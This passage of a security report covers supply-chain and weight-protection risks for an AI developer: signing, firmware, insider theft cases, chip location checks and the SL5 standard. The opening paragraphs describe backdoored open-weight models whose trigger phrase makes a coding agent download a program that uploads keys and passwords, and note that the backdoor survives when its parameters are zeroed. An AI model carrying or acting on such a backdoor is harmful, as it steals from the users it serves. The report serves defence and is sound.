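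The agent worked normally on ordinary requests. When the phrase appeared, it fetched and ran the program, which uploaded private login keys and files of stored passwords from the working folder. The whole job cost less than $50. The backdoor needed about 43 million trainable parameters, 0.6 per cent of the original model, concentrated in the later layers. Even when the researchers set those parts to zero, the backdoor still worked 77 per cent of the time, so a defender who found them could not remove it just by deleting them.

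ProjectDiscovery's warning concerned "abliterated" models, copies from which someone has removed the trained refusals. Users expect such a copy to behave differently from the original and often get it from a stranger, so a backdoor is easy to hide in one. The $50 does not include persuading a company to install the model or getting the model to read the trigger phrase. The second step may be easier than the first if the model runs a coding agent, since an attacker could put the phrase in a public bug report.

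Other experiments suggest that the result isn't limited to one model. Mada, in *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, put backdoors aimed at particular software projects into five open-weight models with different architectures and found it "alarmingly simple and reliable". Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer, needed only ten poisoned examples, about an hour and less than $100 to make a model write code that lets attackers run commands on the user's machine. Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* reports that larger models were easier to compromise than smaller ones. All of these researchers controlled the training, as a malicious supplier would. An outsider who can only plant pages on the web has a harder task (see the section on secure engineering).

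Buyers have few good ways to look for such a backdoor. In February 2026 Microsoft announced research on finding backdoors in open-weight models, including a practical scanner, in *Detecting backdoored language models at scale*. In the experiments in *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, the defender has the weights but not the training data, which is a buyer's usual position. The experiments also assume that the defender knows what the attacker wants the model to do. Northmoor wouldn't know that about a model from a stranger, so it should not treat a clean scan as proof that the model has no backdoor.

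Restricting the program around the model can give more protection. ProjectDiscovery's attack needed an agent that could contact an unknown address, run what it downloaded and read stored keys. Blocking any one of these actions would have prevented the theft, even if nobody had found the backdoor.

Purchased datasets raise similar problems on a larger scale. Northmoor can check that the files match the hashes its supplier sent, but it cannot read ten million documents. Some datasets also come with loading scripts, which can run commands like any other program.

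### Signatures and records for weights

To sign a model, its publisher computes a hash of every file, lists the hashes and signs the list with a secret key. The buyer recomputes the hashes and checks the signature, which reveals any change made after signing. Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* calls for platforms that distribute models to enforce signing. This would make it harder to pass off an altered copy as the original. But a signature proves only where a model came from and that nobody has changed it since, not that it behaves well, so ProjectDiscovery could still sign its backdoored model under its own name.

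Northmoor has to protect its own weights from tampering in the same way. If the safety team signs the hash of the model it tested, and the inference service loads only that model, a file that an engineer swaps in after testing won't run. A prototype from Anthropic covers a later stage, when the weights are already in memory, by checking that production answers come from a particular set of weights.

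An insider could also tamper before the tests. Northmoor therefore needs a provenance record that ties the finished weights to how it made them:

- the hashes of the training data, after filtering;
- the exact version of the training code and its settings;
- the snapshot from which each stage started, and the hash of the one it produced;
- who started, changed or approved the run.

The training system should sign each entry as it writes it, and nobody who can change the data should be able to edit the record. If an engineer adds poisoned documents after filtering, the data will no longer match the recorded hash. If the engineer adds them before the system computes the hash, the data will match and the check won't detect the poisoning. The record would still let Northmoor look up later which models had trained on those documents and who had handled them.

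Nobody can check a signed record of a model's training the way an outsider checks a reproducible build. Repeating the training would cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, and small rounding differences between GPUs would probably produce different weights anyway. A buyer of someone else's model has even less evidence, since most publishers release the weights without the data, and has to trust the publisher's account of the training even if it is signed.

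### Servers and their firmware

A server starts by running firmware, low-level software stored in its chips. Malware in firmware can survive reinstalling the operating system and hide from security programs that run on that system. Lava Labs ranked firmware and hardware integrity first among ten security risks for AI data centres, according to SecurityWeek's *AI Data Centers Are Being Built Faster Than They Can Be Secured*. The five risks it rated most severe all operate below the operating system, are hard to detect and can affect a whole cluster.

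Modern servers can check firmware as they start. A small program fixed in the processor verifies the maker's signature on the first piece of firmware before running it, and each piece then verifies the next. A security chip can also record a hash of each piece, and Northmoor compares these hashes with the values the maker publishes. It should do this when a server arrives, before connecting the server to anything, and again after every repair.

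Machines in the rented cluster need the same check whenever they are reassigned to a new customer. Lava Labs points out that data centres reassign GPU machines between unrelated customers, so a previous customer who altered the firmware could spy on the next. Northmoor depends on the provider to run this check or let Northmoor run it.

Most servers also contain a management controller, a small separate computer with its own network connection. Staff use it to restart the server or reinstall its operating system remotely, even when the main machine is off. An intruder who controls it can do the same, whatever the login rules on the main machine. Northmoor should keep these controllers on a separate network that few people can reach, replace the factory passwords, and update their firmware as promptly as other software.

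The checks are meant to confirm that the firmware came from the maker. They do not detect flaws or deliberate backdoors in the maker's own code, and the source code is usually secret. If a thief had stolen the maker's signing key, malicious firmware signed with it would pass. Northmoor also cannot inspect the circuits inside a chip. A specialist laboratory could open one and photograph its layers, but this destroys the chip and provides little evidence about the others in the box.

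Northmoor can at least make tampering in transit harder. It can buy directly from the maker, use sealed and tracked shipments, compare a few boards with reference photographs, and decide only after delivery which servers will hold the weights, so that an attacker can't know which ones to alter. It relies on the chip makers' own security for the rest, which the next section covers.

### Vendors with data or credentials

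Some suppliers handle Northmoor's confidential data but deliver nothing it could inspect. A labelling firm's workers see Northmoor's fine-tuning examples, a log service stores its customers' requests, and the payroll company has its researchers' home addresses. In November 2025 OpenAI disclosed that an intruder had taken the names and email addresses of some of its API customers from Mixpanel, its web analytics provider, without entering OpenAI's own systems.

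Credentials stolen from a vendor can do more harm than stolen data. Okta, which manages logins for other companies, at first estimated that the Lapsus$ break-in might have affected up to 366 customers, but its final investigation found that the intruder had accessed the Okta accounts of only two customers. A gateway like LiteLLM poses a similar risk if an outside company runs it, because it needs keys to every model provider its customers use.

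Companies commonly vet vendors with a security questionnaire. This can weed out careless vendors, but the answers describe the controls a vendor thinks it has. In the summer of 2026, LiteLLM could have truthfully described signed images, a private release repository and an account tied to one laptop, even though the master key was already public. The team probably believed that someone had dealt with it.

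Northmoor has more control over the data and access it gives vendors. It can strip names from logs before sending them, give each vendor a separate key that expires, and keep a list of those keys so that it can cancel them within an hour of learning of a breach. The contract should require the vendor to report a breach quickly, because a thief who starts testing stolen keys after four and a half hours will have finished long before a monthly report arrives. Northmoor also needs to check the examples the labelling firm returns, since one of the firm's workers could tamper with them.

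### Who vets which supplier

Vetting a downloaded model is secure engineering. It requires knowledge of how models fail, and the remedies are to test the model and build limits into the software around it.

Company-wide security includes vetting cleaning contractors, whose staff have keys to the machine room, and the firm that maintains the cooling system. Lava Labs lists insecure facility management systems among its ten risks, and dense GPU clusters are very sensitive to heat. An attacker who got into the cooling system through the supplier's remote login could stop Northmoor's service without touching its models or code.

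Package security belongs to both information security and secure engineering. Engineers decide which packages to use, pin their versions, and keep build tools away from secrets. The company's security staff protect the engineers' accounts and revoke keys that leak. LiteLLM's engineers rebuilt their release process after March, but it failed in October because a key that should have been revoked in May still worked.

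## Information security at chip and equipment makers

Northmoor can check that a server's firmware carries its maker's signature, but the check is worthless if someone has stolen the maker's signing key. Northmoor therefore depends on the security of several hardware firms, most of which it has never dealt with.

### Who makes an AI chip

A chip designer such as Nvidia or AMD draws up the circuits and writes the firmware but does not own a chip factory. It sends its design files to a foundry, most often Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes the chips on discs of silicon called wafers. The foundry buys its machines from toolmakers such as ASML and Tokyo Electron. Memory makers such as SK Hynix supply the fast memory that sits beside the processor, and server builders such as Supermicro assemble the finished machines. Google designs its own AI chips, so it is both an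 AI developer and a hardware firm.

| Firm | Its own secrets | What it holds for others |
|---|---|---|
| Chip designer | Design files, firmware source code, signing keys | Customers' orders and technical problems |
| Foundry | Manufacturing recipes | The designs of competing customers |
| Toolmaker | Machine designs and control software | Details of the foundries' processes |
| Memory maker | Memory designs, methods of stacking chips | Designers' plans for future products |
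| Server builder | Board designs, management firmware, signing keys | Customers' names, addresses and configurations |

A manufacturing recipe records the settings for each of the hundreds of steps that make a chip, such as which gas removes material from a layer and for how long. A rival can buy a finished chip and photograph its layers, but the photographs don't show the settings. Foundries spend years refining the settings to raise the yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. If a wafer holds 60 large chips, raising the yield from 50 to 70 per cent gives 42 working chips instead of 30 for almost the same cost.

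Stolen hardware secrets, like research insights, are useful only to someone who can apply them, since a chip design is little use without a foundry that can make it. Thieves gain most when they already have factories and engineers but lack particular details. A country cut off by export controls from the best chips and tools is roughly in this position.

### Secrets, products and verification

A hardware firm has three security tasks, each with a different attacker. One is company-wide information security, which protects the firm's own secrets from thieves who want to copy its technology. A foundry does this much as Northmoor does, with access rules, staff vetting and locked doors.

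The firm also has to make products that its customers can trust. Even if it protects all its own secrets, its chips can have flaws that let an attacker harm a customer. For example, an attacker might exploit a firmware bug to spy on the next user of a server. The firm fixes such flaws by changing the chip or its code, so this work is the hardware counterpart of the secure engineering of AI systems.

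Some governments also want chips with features that let others verify where the chips are or how their owners use them. The likely attacker is then the customer. A smuggler who wants a chip to report a false location is much harder to defend against than a remote hacker, because the smuggler owns the chip, can open it, and can work on it for as long as necessary. The nearest parallel in earlier sections is a dishonest cloud provider trying to defeat confidential computing.

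All three tasks depend on the same signing keys. Anyone who steals one from the company can sign malicious firmware for its products, and with certain keys can also forge the reports that verification relies on.

### Code signing and the hardware root of trust

Code signing lets a chip refuse firmware that its maker did not approve.

1. The maker generates a pair of matching keys. The secret key creates signatures, and the public key can only check them. The maker keeps the secret key in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device designed to sign files without ever releasing the key.
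2. In the factory, the maker burns a hash of the public key into the chip's fuses, tiny links that can change only once. The chip also contains a short startup program in memory that nobody can rewrite. Together these form the hardware root of trust, the part that the other checks depend on and that nothing else checks.
3. When engineers finish a version of the firmware, the security module signs its hash. The maker ships the firmware with the signature and the public key.
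4. When the chip starts, the startup program hashes the supplied public key and compares the result with the fuses. If they match, it uses the key to check the signature, and it runs the firmware only if the signature is valid.
5. That firmware checks the next piece in the same way, and so on up to the operating system.

An attacker who changes one byte of the firmware changes its hash, so the signature no longer matches. Supplying a different public key doesn't help, because its hash would not match the one stored in the chip's fuses. The attacker could instead try an old version that the maker signed but that has a known flaw. Many chips prevent this by storing a minimum version number that can only be raised.

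With the secret key, an attacker can sign malicious firmware that every chip of that model accepts. The attacker still needs a way to install it, such as an administrator's login or physical access to the server. Once installed, the firmware can give the attacker access that lasts even after Northmoor reinstalls all the server's software. Northmoor might still notice that the firmware's hash differs from the published one, unless the malicious code runs early enough to falsify the recorded hash.

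Other keys do different damage.

| Stolen key | What the thief can do | What the maker can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate key for Windows software | Make malware look like the maker's own program | Revoke the certificate and ask Microsoft to block it |
| Firmware signing key | Sign malicious firmware for every chip of that model | Switch the chips to a spare key, if they have one |
| One chip's attestation key | Pass off another machine as that chip | Reject that one key |
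| Key that certifies attestation keys | Invent any number of chips that seem genuine | Issue new certificates for all the genuine chips |

A firmware key can be impossible to replace in chips that customers already own, because it is set by burning fuses in the chip, which can't be undone. In 2023 a ransomware gang published keys stolen from the computer maker MSI. Binarly, a firmware security company, said they included keys for Boot Guard, Intel's system for checking firmware at startup, that affected 116 MSI products.

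Makers can limit the damage from a stolen key by using a separate key for each product and building in spare ones. They can also keep the most important keys offline and require several people, each with a smart card, to be present before the module signs anything. An attacker who controls the build system may not need to steal a key, because the module will sign whatever the system submits. In the October 2026 attack on LiteLLM, though not the March one, the project's own pipeline signed the malware. A chip maker therefore has to control who can request a signature and compare the log of signatures with its planned releases.

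### The Nvidia breach of 2022

In February 2022 the Lapsus$ group broke into Nvidia and claimed to have taken a terabyte of data. Nvidia confirmed that the intruders had taken employees' credentials and some proprietary information. Lapsus$ demanded that Nvidia remove a limit that slowed cryptocurrency mining on some of its graphics cards, and later that it open-source its drivers, the programs through which an operating system controls the cards. The group then published some of the stolen data.

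The published files contained two certificates that Nvidia had used to sign Windows software, along with their secret keys. One had expired in 2014 and the other in 2018, but Windows still loaded drivers signed with certificates this old because Microsoft did not want old hardware to stop working. Within days, security researchers found hacking tools that carried Nvidia's signature, including a program that extracts passwords from a computer's memory.

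Losing the two driver-signing certificates was serious because criminals could use them to sign malicious drivers, which run with some of the highest privileges on a computer. Losing the key for GPU firmware would have been much more serious. Administrators could set Windows to block the two certificates, and signatures made with them did not make any GPU accept altered firmware.

The signed malware put Windows users at risk, including people who had never bought anything from Nvidia. Nvidia could have avoided this part of the harm with little effort by destroying the old secret keys once it no longer needed them.

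### Linwei Ding and Google's AI supercomputers

Insiders can usually steal trade secrets without hacking. Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential information from Google's network to his personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the pages to his own computer.

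The pages covered the design and workings of Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) chips and its GPU systems, a custom network card, and the software that coordinates thousands of chips into one supercomputer. While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and founded another, Zhisuan. He circulated a document about Zhisuan that mentioned experience with Google's computing platform and included the words "we just need to replicate and upgrade it", according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*.

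Prosecutors charged Ding in March 2024 and expanded the case in February 2025 to seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. His lawyers argued that the documents were not trade secrets and that he "never used them, he never transferred them", according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent*. In January 2026 a jury convicted him on all 14 counts.

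On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all seven of Ding's espionage convictions because the evidence did not show that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to The Standard's *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*. He upheld the seven theft convictions, and on 1 September he sentenced Ding to 12 months minus one day in prison and two years of supervised release. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that the standard range was zero to six months, which the judge thought too low for the seriousness of the conduct.

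The Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage counts, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, the start-up programme MiraclePlus and three firms linked to it. The department said MiraclePlus had given Zhisuan seed money. MiraclePlus denied investing in Zhisuan, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*.

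The copying continued for about a year, which matters more to Google's security staff than whom Ding meant to help. According to the original indictment, he pasted text from Google's files into the Notes program on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them, which helped him avoid immediate detection. A monitor that looked for known confidential files leaving the network could easily have missed these PDFs. A limit on outbound speed would not have helped either, because 2,000 pages of plain text come to about 6 megabytes, which a one-megabit-per-second connection carries in under a minute.

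Prosecutors also alleged that an intern used Ding's badge several times to make him appear to be in the office while he was in China. A door log doesn't show who was holding a badge, but Google could have compared the log with the location of Ding's logins.

### TSMC's recipes and Tokyo Electron

The thieves in the TSMC case photographed screens, so they didn't need to move any files over the network. Chen Li-ming had worked on yield at TSMC before he joined the Taiwan subsidiary of Tokyo Electron, one of TSMC's suppliers. He wanted TSMC to use Tokyo Electron's etching machines, which remove material from a wafer, for more steps of its newest processes.

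From August 2023 to June 2025, a former TSMC engineer asked former colleagues to open confidential files on their work laptops so he could photograph the files, or to send him their own photographs. They met in TSMC conference rooms, at a Japanese-style pub and in two of the engineers' homes, according to 聯合新聞網's *高院駁回上訴 台積洩密案判刑定讞 前工程師發監*, a report from Taiwan's United Daily News group.

The files described TSMC's 2-nanometre process and its successor, the 14-angstrom (1.4-nanometre) process. These names are now labels for generations of technology rather than measurements. Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case* calls the second process 14-nanometre, probably a translation error, since the Taiwanese report describes it as TSMC's most advanced.

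Taiwanese prosecutors charged the engineers under the National Security Act, which protects "national core key technologies". They also charged Tokyo Electron's subsidiary with failing to supervise Chen, the first time they had indicted a company under the act for leaking such technology. The Intellectual Property and Commercial Court ruled in April 2026, and on 30 July the Supreme Court rejected the two engineers' appeals.

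| Defendant | Role | Sentence | Status at 30 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen Li-ming | Former TSMC engineer who collected the files | 10 years | Final |
| Chen Wei-chieh | TSMC engineer who leaked the 14-angstrom files | 6 years | Final |
| Wu Ping-chun | TSMC engineer | 3 years | Final |
| Ko Yi-ping | TSMC engineer | 2 years | Final |
| Lu Yi-yin | Tokyo Electron manager who deleted evidence | 10 months, suspended, and NT$1 million | Under appeal |
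| Tokyo Electron Taiwan | Employer | Fine of NT$150 million (about $5 million), suspended for three years | Final |

The company, which had settled with TSMC, must pay NT$100 million to TSMC and NT$50 million to the treasury as conditions of the suspension. Investigators found TSMC material in the company's cloud storage, but its Japanese parent said it had found no evidence that the 2-nanometre technology had reached third parties.

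Chen Li-ming's sentence is about ten times as long as Ding's, but the charges required proof of different things. For the American espionage counts, prosecutors had to prove that Ding meant or knew his conduct would help a foreign government. The Taiwanese court convicted the engineers of taking protected technology with the intention of using it abroad, and use by a Japanese supplier met that requirement.

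The case also shows how difficult it is to guard secrets from a supplier. TSMC has to tell toolmakers something about its processes so that they can improve their machines, and Chen's job gave him an ordinary reason to stay in touch with his old colleagues. Controls on file transfers would not have stopped someone from photographing a laptop in a pub. TSMC could have blocked confidential files from opening outside its buildings, but some of the photography took place inside them. It could also have watched for engineers who opened files unrelated to their work. TSMC said in August 2025 that routine monitoring had uncovered the unauthorised activity, which by then had gone on for nearly two years.

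### How a chip can show where it is

US export rules restrict the sale of advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers get around them by buying chips through companies in other countries. The Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. This wide range shows how little officials know about where chips go after a sale, so some legislators want to use the chips themselves to help track their location.

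Satellite positioning is a poor way to verify a chip's location, because its signals are weak inside a data centre and fairly easy to fake. A signed, timed response is harder to fake.

1. A verification server at a known place sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that should never leave it, and sends the signature back.
3. The server stops the clock and checks the signature. Because nobody could have predicted the number, nobody could have prepared the answer in advance.
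4. The server converts the delay into a maximum distance.

Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond, and no signal travels faster. The server's message has to reach the chip and come back, so a delay of *t* milliseconds means the chip is at most 150 × *t* km away. Suppose an exporter sells chips to a data centre in Singapore and has a verification server in the same city. If a chip answers after 5 milliseconds, it is within 750 km of the server. It can't be in China, because the nearest part, the island of Hainan, is about 2,000 km from Singapore, and an answer from there would take at least 13 milliseconds.

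An answer after 20 milliseconds would show only that the chip is within 3,000 km of the server. The chip could be in Hainan, or it could be near the server on a congested network. Signals in optical fibre travel at only about two-thirds of the speed of light and cables rarely run straight, so a chip whose owner isn't cheating always looks farther away than it is. Signing also takes time, and each millisecond adds 150 km to the limit. The server should not subtract the usual signing time, because an attacker who found a way to sign faster could then make a chip appear closer than it is.

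A smuggler can delay a chip's answer but can't make it travel faster than light. Relaying messages through a computer in Singapore doesn't help, because they still have to travel to the chip and back. To make the chip seem closer, the smuggler would have to extract its secret key and put the key in a computer near the server. TEE.fail extracted such keys cheaply, but from the processor beside the GPU, not the GPU itself. Someone smuggling 10,000 chips would need 10,000 keys, unless one design flaw exposed them all.

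A location check cannot show who is using a chip. If a Chinese company rents GPUs in Malaysia over the internet, the check would correctly report that the GPUs are in Malaysia.

### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

In December 2025 Nvidia announced monitoring software for data-centre operators that could also estimate where their GPUs were. An Nvidia official said it would estimate location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers, and would be about as precise as other internet-based location services. That is enough to suggest a country but not a building. The software would work first on Blackwell chips. Nvidia described it as optional for customers and read-only, meaning it reports on a GPU but can't change how the GPU runs.

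Optional software lets an honest operator show that its chips are where they should be. A smuggler simply won't install it.

The Chip Security Act would require advanced chips to have a way of verifying their location before they are exported. Members of both houses of the US Congress introduced versions of the bill in May 2025, but neither house had passed it by the end of that year. As introduced, it gave the Commerce Department six months to impose the requirement. Exporters would also have to report promptly if they learned that a chip had gone somewhere unauthorised or that someone had tampered with the verification mechanism. The bill did not require a way to switch chips off, but it required the government to study further security mechanisms.

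### Would verification curb smuggling or weaken the chips?

Supporters of compulsory verification argue that officials cannot visit enough data centres to count chips by hand, and that paperwork is easy to forge. In December 2025 US prosecutors described a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, some of which it had relabelled with the name of an invented company. Relabelling may deceive customs officers, but it leaves the key inside each chip unchanged.

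Smugglers could keep their chips offline, so a verifier would have to treat any chip that doesn't respond as suspicious. Suppose an exporter has sold a million chips, of which 10,000 are in smugglers' hands and never respond. If 3 per cent of the rest are also unresponsive because they are in storage or under repair, that adds 29,700, and only about a quarter of the unresponsive chips are smuggled. Investigators would do better to compare response rates by buyer. A company whose entire order of 2,000 chips has stopped responding is far more suspicious than one with 60 of 2,000 unresponsive.

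Nvidia has argued against building government controls into chips. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that its GPUs do not and should not have back doors (hidden ways in) or kill switches, because hackers and hostile states could exploit them. He compared them to the Clipper chip, a 1990s US government scheme that gave officials a way to decrypt private phone calls. It failed partly because researchers found flaws in it. Days earlier, China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back-door risks in its H20 chip. Nvidia could therefore lose customers over even a harmless feature if they distrust it.

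Reber's argument is strong against kill switches. If a maker could disable any of its chips remotely, so could a thief with the right key, and Northmoor might lose its whole cluster within a minute. The argument is much weaker against signed, timed responses, because modern AI chips already sign random numbers for attestation and Nvidia has built location software on similar functions. Nvidia also has a commercial reason to oppose rules that would make its chips harder to sell abroad.

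Location checks add some attack surface. Every chip needs a path to an outside server, which conflicts with keeping a model's weights on a network with no outside connection. The verifier also builds a list of where valuable chips are, which would be useful to thieves or a foreign intelligence service. An operator could reduce both risks by placing a verification server inside the data centre and letting only the signed results out, provided the verifier can trust that nobody has moved the server.

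## Whether a state attacker can be kept out, and at what cost

A foreign intelligence service might want a list of AI chip locations, but it would want a leading model's weights far more. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3, RAND's security level meant to stop criminal gangs and dishonest employees but not a state.

The newspaper cited two unnamed people. According to Daily Sabah, Reuters could not verify the report, and neither company immediately answered its request for comment. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied the companies' practices, said on the record that the companies were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", according to Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*. Rosen now heads research at the policy institute IAPS, according to UDN's *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足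 遭大陸駭客入侵風險高*, and wants the US government more involved, so she is not a neutral judge.

Anthropic said it had invested significantly in protecting its weights, and that companies and governments would have to keep working together on the problem. It had already acknowledged in its August risk report that its protections were insufficient against sophisticated insiders or states using advanced methods, and said it did not believe any leading developer had reached the necessary level. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, that admission is better evidence than two anonymous sources, although it covers Anthropic's defences only up to 15 July.

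The information about OpenAI is older, from 2025, when people at the company described tighter rules to the *Financial Times*, according to Babel's summary of the story. OpenAI kept much of its technology on systems with no internet connection, required fingerprints to enter some rooms, and let nothing connect to the internet without approval, to protect its weights. Staff working on the o1 model, code-named Strawberry, had to check that a colleague was in the "Strawberry tent" before discussing it in a shared office. These measures are serious but didn't cover everything, since outside researchers say they reached OpenAI's shared code repository a year later.

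Progress on RAND's scale seems to have been slow. Jeffrey Ladish guessed in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (February 2024) that most labs were between SL2 and SL3. Ladish runs Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, and used to work on Anthropic's security team. If he and the Financial Times' sources are both right, the leading labs have gained less than one level in almost three years. Meanwhile, attackers have improved. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) describes AI as having collapsed the gap in labour and tools between state-sponsored operations and individuals.

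### What level 5 would require

In Ladish's example, SL4 might be enough for a lab ranked 400th on a state's list of targets. A lab near the top of the list needs SL5. A comment on *The Checklist*, an essay about what success in AI safety would involve, argues that the weights of a transformative model would be so valuable that even SL5 might not be enough.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security*, by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), is the most detailed attempt to say what SL5 means in practice, though the March 2026 text is a preliminary draft. The team belongs to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort whose technical group of about 100 people includes security engineers from leading labs. The draft is an overlay on SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls. It covers 43 controls in 10 families and concentrates on buildings, hardware and staff, because a lab can't acquire those quickly.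 For example, a chip designer has to settle a chip's security features before the design goes to the factory, so a lab that wants chips able to block access from their host computer must ask for them years ahead.

Under the draft, all work on the most sensitive models takes place on a network with no outside connection. The network contains "weight enclaves", smaller isolated areas that hold the weights and run only approved, signed code. Northmoor could not sell access to a model kept on this network, because customers could not reach it. The draft treats this as acceptable because it focuses mainly on a lab close to automating AI research, whose best models would earn more by doing research inside the company than by answering customers.

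**Shielding.** Computers emit faint radio signals, and a skilled attacker with an antenna can sometimes extract information from them. The draft requires shielded rooms with filtered power supplies and no wireless devices. It also requires shielded cabinets for the machines that process the most sensitive weights. These cabinets weaken signals by 100 decibels, so only one ten-billionth of the power gets out. In open space a signal weakens with the square of the distance, so this is equivalent to moving the antenna 100,000 times farther away, from 10 metres to 1,000 kilometres. The cabinets would also hinder a model that tried to send messages by varying its machine's emissions. Thiergart and colleagues have not decided whether every cabinet needs the full 100 decibels.

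The draft requires hardware that limits how fast data can leave an enclave. Each enclave must fit in one facility, and no network may connect it directly to another enclave. Data too large for the limited connection has to travel on encrypted drives.

This rule may prevent a lab from training one model at several sites. In the usual method, each site works on different text and calculates an adjustment for every weight, and the sites combine their adjustments before taking the next step. For Northmoor's model, one full set of adjustments would fill about a terabyte. If a training run took 500,000 steps over 100 days, the sites would have to exchange a terabyte every 17 seconds. A courier could carry that much data, but one delivery a day would leave 5,000 steps between exchanges, and the sites' copies of the model would diverge.

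Thiergart and colleagues suggest, as a speculative alternative, that sites doing reinforcement learning could combine their results once a day by courier. They also ask whether encrypted long-distance links could ever be safe enough to make couriers unnecessary. The draft already allows such links for less sensitive traffic, protected by two encryption devices from different makers so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the data. Using couriers is also a risk, because it gives someone a legitimate reason to leave the building with a drive.

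**Vetting and escorts.** Only people with the highest of five internal clearances may enter the protected rooms unescorted, and everyone else needs an escort with that clearance. Two authorised people must always be present, so staffing one room around the clock takes at least nine full-time staff, not counting cover for holidays and illness. Every access point to the isolated network is in a protected room, so the rule, taken literally, requires each researcher who uses the network to have either the top clearance or a constant escort.

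Staff would fill in a private version of SF-86, the long form for US government clearance applicants. A company can check the answers only against sources it may lawfully use, and the draft leaves open whether that is enough without government help. The forms would also be worth stealing because they ask about debts, relationships and foreign contacts. Ladish recalls that Chinese state hackers took 22 million such records from the US government.

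Even with all these protections, a lab still needs secure engineering of its AI systems, because it has to bring in data. The draft would have the lab hold outside data in a separate area until software has screened it for poisoning and other attacks, with people reviewing what the software flags. Thiergart and colleagues admit that the best available screening is insufficient against sophisticated attackers, so a state might still get poisoned data into the lab even if it could not steal the weights.

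### Why ordinary data-centre standards fall short

Labs can already choose from many security standards. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) examined several widely used ones, including SP 800-53, ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2, for data centres where a single owner trains leading models. It found that the standards work well in the settings they were written for and that many of their controls still apply in these data centres, but some of their assumptions do not.

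| Usual assumption | In a training cluster |
|---|---|
| Traffic passes a few points where a device can inspect it | Most traffic runs between machines inside the cluster, often with nowhere to inspect it |
| A backup is one more file to protect | Each snapshot is a portable copy of the model |
| Staff can isolate a suspicious machine | Stopping machines wastes expensive computing time |
| A buyer can press suppliers for better security | Only a few firms make the hardware, so the buyer has little leverage |
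| Leaked signals matter only at classified sites | A state may consider the weights worth the trouble |

The foundation recommends starting with NIST's controls for high-impact systems and writing an overlay for AI clusters, as the SL5 draft also does. Operators should give snapshot storage and the network used to manage the servers some of their strongest protection. They also need plans for incidents not listed in ordinary standards, such as weight theft or a sabotaged training run.

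NIST has begun to fill the gap with a draft, SP 800-239, which the law firm Wiley Rein summarises in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026). The draft describes how an AI data centre works, the threats to it, and protections for access, management, computing and storage. It warns that attackers can intercept traffic when several sites train a model together over public networks, the same problem that led the SL5 Task Force to require couriers. The foundation left aside data centres shared by several customers, such as the one Northmoor rents from, but the draft covers them.

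The NIST draft is voluntary, and its comment period ended on 25 September. It leaves buildings, power and cooling, suppliers and staff to a related project. A state that can't break in over the network would probably target those instead, so the NIST draft is not a substitute for the SL5 standard. The two complement each other fairly well, since the SL5 draft concentrates on facilities, hardware supply and people.

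### Would states try, and would it matter?

The case for spending heavily on keeping out state attackers assumes that they will try to steal the weights, that a theft would do serious harm, and that defence can succeed.

There is good evidence that states will try to break in. According to an account that Schneier quotes in *AI as Cyberattacker*, Anthropic detected a campaign in September 2025 against roughly thirty organisations, including large technology companies, and attributed it with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers used Anthropic's own coding tool and succeeded in a small number of cases, but the account does not identify model weights as a target. Ladish expects that a theft of weights has already happened, though none has been confirmed. He points out that most targets listed in leaked NSA files never appeared in public reports of attacks.

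The harms from a stolen model would be misuse and a faster AI race, as Zabel and Muehlhauser feared in 2019. Ladish's group removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 2 for a few hundred dollars. Ladish argues that a government desperate enough to steal a model is unlikely to follow the developer's safety plans.

How much a theft matters depends on how far ahead the victim is. If open models will match the stolen model in six months, the thief gets its capabilities only six months early. That may matter little for an ordinary chatbot, but it could matter a great deal for a model that speeds up AI research, because the thief could use those months to build its successor.

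Perfect security would stop a rival state from stealing an AI company's discoveries, but the state could still make them independently. On 2 December the NSA said that unspecified discoveries by AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption, although it and other officials said in a joint statement that the risk was not immediate or widespread. UDN reports that a rival state could in theory use the discoveries to read large amounts of sensitive Western data, whether it stole them or made them itself.

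Some espionage might make the world safer. A government that learns its rival is far from building a dangerous system may feel less pressure to skip safety tests, and spies can help check that another country is keeping to a treaty. But neither benefit requires a copy of the weights. A network built to SL5 would hide a lab's progress along with its weights, so the lab would need to reassure rivals deliberately, which it could do by publishing test results or admitting inspectors.

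### Can the defence succeed?

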